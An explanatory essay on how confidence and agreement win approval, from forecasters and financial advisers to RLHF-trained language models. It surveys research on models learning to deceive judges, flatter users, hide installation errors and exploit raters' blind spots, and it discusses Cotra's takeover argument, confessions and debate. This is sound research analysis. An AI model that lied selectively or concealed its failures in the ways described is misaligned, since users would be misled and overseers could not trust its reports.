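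Some clients may have good reasons to listen to hedgehogs. Tschoegl, who spent six years forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank, found that fund managers consulted several forecasters to learn the range of possible outcomes as well as the most likely one. Suppose four foxes forecast growth of 1%, 1%, 2% and 2%, a pessimistic hedgehog forecasts −3% and an optimistic one 6%. The average is 1.5% with or without the hedgehogs, but their forecasts show the manager how badly or how well things could go. Tschoegl and Armstrong add that a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus becomes redundant. This is a reasonable defence of hedgehogs who advise fund managers, but someone who hears only one of them on television doesn't learn the range of possible outcomes.

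### Sports pundits on Twitter

Television producers choose which pundits viewers see, so a confident pundit's success might reflect the producers' taste rather than the audience's. In *Pundits*, Smith and Wooten (2013) therefore studied Twitter, where users choose whom to follow. They collected more than a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to pick out 1.6 million predictions. They measured confidence by word choice, so a prediction that one team would "destroy" another counted as more confident than a prediction that it would "beat" the other team. They estimated how confidence and accuracy were related to follower count, adjusting for factors such as account age and how often the owner tweeted.

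| Estimated gain in followers | Professional pundits | Amateur pundits |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting every game correctly | 3.5% | 7% |
| Being consistently confident | Almost 17% | Almost 20% |

Amateurs have no network or newspaper to please, so Smith and Wooten conclude that the demand for confidence comes from the audience. Neither group was very accurate. Science 2.0 reports that professionals were right 47% of the time and amateurs 45%.

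The study may understate how much people value skill. Many pundits made only a few predictions, and someone tossing a coin to predict 13 games would get four to nine right about 90% of the time. One season's results are therefore mostly luck, and it makes sense for followers to give them little weight. Confidence is more of a habit, so a few tweets probably reveal it better than a few predictions reveal skill. People may also follow sports pundits for fun, and a prediction that one team will destroy another is more fun to read than a cautious one. The study also can't rule out that having a large following makes people write more boldly.

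### How competition raises confidence

Laboratory experiments can vary an adviser's confidence directly. In three experiments by Price et al., two fictional financial advisers had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise, and students tended to prefer an overconfident adviser. In the second and third experiments, the advisers' confidence also affected how knowledgeable students thought they were. These experiments are the main early evidence for the confidence heuristic.

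The students' choice has a more charitable explanation. An adviser who gives one stock a 90% chance of rising and another a 10% chance separates them more clearly than an adviser who says 60% and 40%. If both advisers favour the same stocks, a client who only wants to know which to buy loses nothing by choosing the more extreme one. But the client would lose out when deciding how much to invest, because that depends on the probabilities.

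*GPT has become financially literate* (2023) applies this finding to AI, arguing that if people treat AI advisers like human ones, they will believe a wrong answer that a language model states confidently. That was an assumption at the time, but Steyvers and colleagues later found that confident wording makes people more confident in a model's answers.

Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore's *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011) examined what happens when advisers have to compete for clients. Ariely (2009), in *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise*, describes what appears to be an early version of the experiment:

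1. Four volunteers acted as advisers. Each estimated the weight of a person in a photograph by spreading percentages over ranges of weight. A cautious adviser might put 70% on one range and 15% on each of the ranges next to it, while a more confident one might put 100% on a single range.
2. Other volunteers, the buyers, saw how each adviser had spread the percentages, but not which weights they referred to.
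3. Each buyer chose one adviser to buy from, then guessed the person's weight and earned money for a correct guess.
4. The game continued with new photographs, so buyers could take an adviser's earlier mistakes into account.

If advisers are honest, a buyer should choose the one who claims to be 100% certain. But that gives advisers who want customers a reason to exaggerate, and over the rounds their advice became more precise without becoming more accurate.

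Buyers in later rounds tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise* reports that their preference for confidence outweighed this. The escalation disappeared when each buyer could only decide whether to buy from a single adviser. Advisers in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* were overconfident even without competitors, and overconfidence helped them sell advice, but competition increased their overconfidence. This happened even when the advisers differed in quality, where competition might have been expected to favour the better ones.

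Competition can encourage exaggeration even when everyone checks the results. Suppose two forecasters both think an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the one with the better score wins a prize. If one says 60% and the other says 100%, the second wins whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. The first could respond by saying 100% too, to force a tie. Under the squared-difference rule, the average penalty is 0.24 points for saying 60% and 0.40 for saying 100%, so both forecasters have become less accurate to compete. LeCompte summarises a 2007 model by Kenneth Lichtendahl and Robert Winkler that reaches the same general conclusion, that competing forecasters gain by stating extreme probabilities.

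### Financial analysts and advisers

Accuracy helps financial analysts' careers, but so does optimism. In *Analyzing the Analysts* (2003), Harrison Hong and Jeffrey Kubik compared analysts' forecasts of company earnings with their later job moves. More accurate analysts were more likely to move to prestigious brokerages. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were more optimistic than their peers had better career prospects. When an analyst's firm had helped a company sell its shares, accuracy mattered less and optimism mattered more.

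Optimism is different from confidence, since an analyst can forecast high earnings tentatively. Here the reward for optimism comes from the analyst's employer, which profits when investors buy shares. Investors may well have preferred a more accurate forecast.

For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar sent trained people to financial advisers to pose as individual investors with different portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a common mistake, such as chasing funds that had recently done well, while others were diversified and low-cost. Advisers often went along with mistakes that were good for their business, and encouraged clients to buy actively managed funds with higher fees even when their existing investments were sensible.

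This study shows that competition for clients hadn't eliminated advice that cost them money. It measured conflicts of interest, not confidence, and doesn't show that clients preferred advisers who agreed with them.

Investors can check an adviser's fees much sooner than they can judge the adviser's skill from their returns. Suppose an adviser beats the market by an average of two percentage points a year, with results that typically vary by six points around that average. It would take about 36 years for the average gain to reach twice its standard error, the usual rough standard for ruling out luck.

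### When errors hurt confident advisers more

Confidence can backfire when people see the speaker's errors. In experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues in 2007 and 2008, people read hypothetical eyewitness testimony. An error badly damaged a confident witness's credibility but did much less harm to that of a less confident witness. Tenney and colleagues suggest that people assume others are well calibrated until they see evidence otherwise.

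Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested this with real incentives. They asked 184 people, mostly students, to estimate weights from photographs of people's heads and shoulders. Each participant received advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen a full-body picture. For the first five photographs, the advice was either always right or always wrong by 20 to 40 pounds, and participants learned the correct weight after each one. The adviser's stated confidence averaged either 95% or 30%.

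The records gave them very different amounts of evidence about the adviser's honesty or self-knowledge. The table shows roughly how often a well-calibrated adviser would have each record:

| Stated confidence | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 in 4 | 1 in 3 million |
| 30% | 1 in 400 | 1 in 6 |

Someone who claims 30% confidence could easily make five errors, but a well-calibrated person who claims 95% confidence almost never would. Accordingly, confidence helped accurate advisers, but participants gave low credibility ratings to confident advisers who were wrong.

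Experts' overconfidence can be harder to detect than errors this obvious. Tetlock's experts were right about 70% of the time when they claimed 90% confidence, so they would typically get three of ten such predictions wrong. A well-calibrated adviser would get at least three wrong about 7% of the time, so even a client who kept careful records couldn't be sure that the adviser was overconfident.

In their second study, Sah and colleagues made feedback unavailable or charged for it. Confident advisers were then more persuasive whether or not they were accurate. People were also less interested in buying performance data on more confident advisers. This is a serious problem for any market that relies on clients to check advisers' performance, because clients are least likely to check the advisers whose confidence most needs testing.

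### Do people dislike uncertain advice?

Advisers can admit uncertainty without losing much credibility if they still sound competent. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies in which people received advice before predicting uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability, or for saying that one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice.

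In experiments reported by Gaertig and Simmons (2023), people were generally at least as willing to follow an estimate when it came with a range. Advisers may not realise this. Gaertig and Simmons cite research suggesting that some advisers exaggerate deliberately because they expect to benefit from it or to be penalised for admitting uncertainty.

These results seem to conflict with Moore's, in which buyers avoided advisers who spread their percentages over several weights. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Nobody can know the score of a game in advance, so an adviser who gives a range may seem well informed. But a person's weight already has a correct answer, and an adviser who is unsure of it may be worse at judging weights. Moore's buyers also had little other information for comparing advisers.

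*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) offers some support for this explanation. People who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, but not when the situation was very certain. How much people rely on the confidence heuristic therefore seems to depend on both the client and the question.

### When do people use a track record?

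Accuracy is more valuable to an adviser when clients can see past records, learn outcomes quickly and deal with the same adviser repeatedly, but none of these conditions guarantees that clients will reward it. The psychologist Christopher Chabris told Big Think about a study in which people preferred a more decisive forecaster whom they knew to be less accurate. Moore's buyers also favoured confidence despite having some information about past errors. In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the record was much harder to ignore because participants had only one adviser and saw five clear results in a row.

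People who get no feedback on advice can still check it against their own opinions. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) found that people generally trusted accurate advisers when they received feedback, and advisers who confidently agreed with them when they didn't. Using agreement as a check can work if the two judgements are independent. On yes-or-no questions, a client who is right 70% of the time will agree with a 90%-accurate adviser 66% of the time, and with a 60%-accurate adviser 54% of the time. Agreement is therefore a weak sign of accuracy. It becomes useless if the adviser learns the client's opinion and repeats it, since even an adviser who knows nothing can then agree every time.

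Quick feedback also helps experts learn how much they know. Cato Unbound's essay names weather forecasters and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professionals. Weather forecasters make explicit predictions and soon find out whether they were right. By contrast, *Overconfidence over the lifespan* notes that police officers become more confident in their ability to detect lies as they gain experience, although the feedback people get in everyday life is often patchy, late and biased. These examples show that feedback can improve experts' calibration, but not that clients then choose the better-calibrated experts.

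Repeat dealing has the least direct support. In principle, it puts an adviser's future business at risk. If exaggeration earns an extra $100 per client today but loses $300 of future business from each client who discovers it, it pays only when fewer than one in three clients will find out. Advisers whose predictions can be checked within a week should be more careful than those whose clients must wait ten years. But buyers and advisers in Moore's experiment dealt with each other repeatedly, and confidence still increased.

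Track records also do little good if the client wants something other than accuracy. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow, then a statistician, found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and warned his superiors against using them. He was told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes."

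## Is telling the truth the cheapest way to win approval?

Telling the truth is probably the easiest way for a model to win approval on questions that readers can check. When readers can't check, making up an answer may be easier, and when they hold a false belief, agreeing with it may win more approval than correcting it. Researchers disagree about how much these exceptions matter for a model trained on all kinds of questions at once.

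There is a good argument that telling the truth is the easiest way to win approval. A capable model can already answer many questions correctly, so it often has little reason to make something up. True statements are automatically consistent because they all describe the same world, while someone who invents one fact may have to invent several more to support it. Readers also catch some falsehoods, so a model that keeps inventing things should lose approval over thousands of ratings. If all this holds, training for approval mostly teaches honesty, even though no rater knows all the answers.

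*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example of how one lie leads to another. Two people can see a photo of a cat, but the judge can't. One of them claims it shows a dog. When the other points out the cat's green eye, the liar has to explain it away, perhaps as a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would show more green just above or below that spot, and the photo has none there.

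### Putting numbers on the argument

Suppose readers approve a true answer with probability *a*, and finding it costs *c*. They approve a polished false answer with probability *b*, and producing it costs *d*. Training favours the truth when

a − c > b − d

The numbers below are invented. Each answer has a penalty for anything that makes it harder for training to reach, such as long reasoning that the developer discourages or a skill that takes many examples to learn. A penalty of 0.05 cancels out five percentage points of approval.

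| | a | c | b | d | True answer (a − c) | False answer (b − d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fact | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.05 | **0.94** | 0.25 |
| Hard question no reader can check | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.40 | **0.65** |
| Unwelcome truth | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.38 | **0.70** |

An easy fact might be the number of days in a leap year. A hard question might be whether two rarely used drugs interact, because the right answer takes a lot of work to find and readers can't tell it from a wrong one. An unwelcome truth might be that antibiotics won't help with a cold, when the reader is sure they will.

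Knowing the truth lowers *c*. If the model already knew about the two drugs, *c* might fall from 0.30 to 0.02, and the true answer would narrowly win, by 0.68 to 0.65. But the model already knows that antibiotics don't cure colds, and even if *c* fell to zero there, the true answer would score 0.40 and the false one 0.70. When *b* is greater than *a*, knowledge alone can't make the truth win. The effort of giving the false answer would also have to exceed *b* minus *a*, which is 0.35 here, and agreeing with someone rarely takes that much effort.

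The shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers behaved similarly. It often claimed that products had features they lacked, although it could apparently still retrieve the facts.

Cross-checking helps by lowering *b*. If a reader asks ten follow-up questions, each with an independent 10% chance of exposing a false answer, only 35% of false answers survive. That would cut *b* in the last row from 0.75 to 0.26, and telling the truth would become the better strategy. However, people who believe antibiotics treat colds will probably ask questions whose false answers also fit their beliefs, so ten more answers may only reassure them. Many raters also see just one exchange.

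Some evidence suggests that made-up answers are hard to keep consistent. Kalai and colleagues discarded answers when a model's two attempts disagreed, which removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the four models. But in the remaining errors, both attempts agreed. Training can also teach consistency. Wen and colleagues found that RLHF made a small model argue more consistently for wrong answers.

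### One model, many questions

A model doesn't learn a separate policy for each question. Suppose 90% of the training questions are easy facts, 5% are hard questions and 5% involve unwelcome truths, and the invented scores are the same as before.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Always give the true answer | 0.89 |
| Always give a false answer | 0.29 |
| Give whichever answer scores higher | 0.91 |

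Always telling the truth wins far more approval than always lying. Lying selectively wins slightly more still, but the model then has to work out which kind of question it is facing. If the penalty for that extra work is more than about 0.03 per question, always telling the truth is the better policy.

This makes the optimistic case plausible, but it depends heavily on the mix of questions. If only half were easy and the rest were split equally between the other two kinds, selective lying would gain 0.14 per question. Easy facts may well become a smaller share of training as models take on harder work.

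### Why trial and error favours persuasion

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals we can measure than goals we can't. For example, I can learn to convince Bob to vote for Alice by trying many strategies and seeing which ones work. This approach doesn't work for helping Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice, because I can't simply observe whether he reached the right conclusion.

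Christiano draws the same contrast between reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty and increasing their knowledge. A thumbs-up is better evidence that the person feels less uncertain than that they know more. In the cost model, trial and error raises *b* and lowers *d* by finding false answers that people like. It can also make true answers more appealing, but a developer who measures only approval has no reason to prefer the true ones.

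Christiano expects that people will at first notice such problems and choose better measures, but that the systems will eventually become too complex for people to correct. His forecast covers companies, governments and whole societies, and it goes much further than the evidence about chatbots.

### Reporting what is true or what people will believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a second problem. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible plan. If a plan would replace the diamond with a fake, the AI has to account for that to predict the picture correctly. So in some sense it knows about the fake, and the developers want it to tell them.

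They could train it to answer questions about situations that people fully understand, and hope that it answers honestly about the others. But two very different systems would do well in that training:

- A *direct translator* reports what the system itself knows, in terms that people understand.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video, and reports that.

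If people label every training example correctly, the two systems give identical answers and training favors neither. If people make mistakes, training favors the simulator because it reproduces them. With 10 wrong labels in 1,000, a perfect translator would match 990 labels and a perfect simulator all 1,000. Later, the translator would report the fake diamond, but if the picture looked right, the simulator would report that all was well.

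Better labels help only up to a point. Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then supplies the right answers. A model that simulates the observers would get these cases wrong, but training might instead produce one that simulates a better-informed person, who knows every trick a person could think of. That model would still be wrong about tricks no person could understand. Even so, a chatbot that made only the mistakes the best-informed people would make would be far more reliable than one that gave the average rater's opinion.

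Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal as soon as they find a plausible way for it to fail. They show that training on human labels doesn't guarantee honesty, but not that it usually produces dishonesty. They also find it plausible at first sight that a model trained on easy cases would answer honestly about hard ones, since it already has the understanding it needs.

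### Why judges' mistakes can reward deception

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra (2022) argues that training on human feedback would actively push a very capable model towards deception. Judges make systematic errors, so on some questions a deceptive answer gets more reward than an honest one. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training a model in the 1400s. If the model discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward by lying about this, or at least softening it, than by being straightforward.

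A model this capable would also understand its judges, including their politics and blind spots. It would therefore need very little effort to work out when a lie would win more approval, which removes the main advantage of always telling the truth. Cotra argues that honesty could at best win as much approval as selective deception, and only if the model never encountered a training situation in which it could see that deception would win more.

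Cotra concludes that such a model would more likely than not take over from humanity. That conclusion also assumes, among other things, that companies race to build the most powerful models they can and take only basic precautions. The narrower claim about approval requires only that judges make predictable mistakes and that a model can predict them. Judges clearly do make predictable mistakes, since crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers and raters tended to favour agreement with the user. It is less clear how well current models can predict what a particular judge will miss.

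Cotra doesn't consider deception during training a disaster in itself. Students, employees and politicians also tell people what they want to hear, which does some harm without threatening everyone. But even this ordinary harm matters to someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a related result mathematically. In their model, the judge sees only part of what an AI did, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer whatever seems best given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats these choices as if the judge had seen everything, so it rewards the AI for how good its work looks.

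On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the behaviour that looks best to a judge is not actually the best, the judge must overestimate it more than the best behaviour, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the greater overestimation *deceptive inflation*. They call the reduced underestimation *overjustification*, because the AI gives up some true value to make its performance easier to see. They compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

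Their main example is an AI that installs software and can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the judge can't tell whether the AI hid a failed installation or never tried. Suppose a successful installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −8 and no attempt 0, and installations succeed half the time. If the judge thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, these invented numbers give:

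| What the AI does | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries, and shows any errors | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any errors | 1.0 | **4.2** |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.6 |

Hiding errors looks best to a judge whose suspicion is below 62.5%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their own version, the AI switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where their theory predicted. The AI doesn't need to intend to deceive, since training favours what the judge prefers.

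More suspicion doesn't always help. In another example, a program prints nothing when it installs successfully. If the judge is too suspicious of silence, the AI learns to produce a long log that the user doesn't want. Similarly, chatbots might learn to give long, unwanted justifications if sceptical raters reward them.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The same events always produce the same observations.
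- The judge's choices follow the value they expect, apart from random errors of the kind in the Bradley–Terry model.
- The judge doesn't know the AI's policy. A perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the AI behaved would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing its work.
- Training has unlimited comparisons and finds the policy that looks best.

The result also applies only when the best-looking policy isn't the best. It shows that RLHF can reward misleading behaviour, but doesn't measure how often real chatbots learn it. Lang and colleagues think the assumption about the judge is optimistic, because real people are less rational.

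Developers could correct for what judges can't see. In four small test cases, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the judge's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those to luck. But this correction requires knowing what each judge believes about the part they can't see. The judge's choices also sometimes contain too little information. For example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden an error, so developers can't learn from the judge's choices how much the judge would mind a hidden error.

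### Is honesty the simpler habit?

Even if selective lying earns slightly more, training might settle on honesty because it is easier to learn. An appendix to *Without specific countermeasures* considers three arguments for this:

| Argument for honesty | Cotra's answer |
|---|---|
| Telling the truth is simpler than keeping track of what is true and what to claim | This could decide a close contest, but people still lie when the reward is large, as undercover agents do |
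| Judges catch a model's clumsy early lies, so it learns that lying is bad and keeps the habit | It could learn many other habits instead, and consistent rewards for deception would probably wear this one down |
| Training has often generalised better than theory predicted | It has been good at producing models that earn high rewards, which doesn't help when deception earns more |

Cotra is probably right that a weak preference for simplicity won't overcome a large reward for lying. But if lying earns more reward than honesty on only a few questions, its advantage across all of training may be small, like the 0.03 in the invented example, and even a weak preference for simplicity could easily outweigh it. Nobody has measured how large that advantage is for a leading model.

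Honesty also may not be simpler. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses cases in which simulating a human would be much simpler and faster than translating what the system knows. One proposed remedy was to reward answers that are harder to predict, on the theory that an honest system has more to report. A dishonest system could earn the same reward by choosing at random among the possibilities that fit what people can see.

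The evidence from current models is mixed. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that language models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed, which supports the idea that sincerity helps. But the models tended to choose the judge's side over their own beliefs. Their arguments against their own beliefs were also rated higher in quality, so the advantage of sincerity doesn't seem to come from better arguments.

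### Can developers make honesty pay?

Better-informed judges lower *b*. To teach a model to be honest with people who believe the Earth is flat, for example, developers could have people who know better rate its answers. Cotra objects that even the best available judges will be wrong about some things, and a capable model could learn to exploit their errors. In the 1400s, the Church's brightest scholars might have penalized a model for saying that the Earth orbits the Sun. This is a serious objection to relying on better judges to control a system that knows far more than anyone, but it matters less for everyday questions, where a doctor or an accountant can already catch many of the errors that other readers miss.

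Developers can also reward honesty separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes work at OpenAI to train a model to write a second output, called a *confession*, about whether its main answer broke any rules. Willison (2026) quotes a passage that compares this to an "anonymous tip line". The model receives a reward for an honest confession, and admitting a fault does not reduce its reward for the original answer.

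According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, OpenAI tested confessions on a version of GPT-5. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed at least half the time when it had misbehaved. This is useful because it is much easier for a judge to check one admitted fault than to search a whole answer for faults.

A judge who can't tell that an answer is wrong will also struggle to tell that a confession reporting no problems is wrong. Confessions should therefore work best when the model admits something the judge can confirm. A model also can't confess to a mistake it hasn't noticed, and many wrong answers are unintentional. A confession doesn't make the original answer less rewarding either, so developers would still have to use it to warn the reader or correct the answer.

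### Are lies easier to refute than to sustain?

Another way to lower *b* is to give the judge a second AI that looks for faults. Irving and colleagues base their proposal for AI debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", though they stress that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

One of their examples shows how a refuter could catch a liar on a question the judge could never answer alone. Suppose Alice gives a false figure for the number of primes below a million:

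1. Alice must also give the number in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these must be wrong too, or they won't add up.
2. Bob points to a half that is wrong, and Alice has to divide it again.
3. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

An honest Alice would win because Bob would have no false figure to point to. The judge only has to add and check one number, and Bob doesn't have to explain the whole subject.

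Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, a program that saw only six pixels of each image, identified 59.4% of the digits when the pixels were chosen at random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could adapt. Unlike a chatbot, which can make up facts, the players could not fake pixels.

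Longer arguments can protect a liar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes *obfuscated arguments*, in which an opponent can only guess where the false step is. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, a guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to show the judge where the argument fails.

Some questions also don't break down into facts that a judge can check. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) contrasts solving a system of equations with choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy, where misleading arguments may let a compelling lie win. The experiments with people fit this distinction fairly well, since judges were far more accurate when debaters could use verified quotations. However, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports that earlier debates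 of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy, even though they were about passages of text. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that even when the verdict is correct, debaters can still choose which true statements to present and how to frame them.

In ordinary RLHF, usually nobody tries to refute an answer before it is judged. Even when raters compare two answers, the models that wrote them don't have to respond to each other. If those models share a misconception, both answers may be wrong in the same way.
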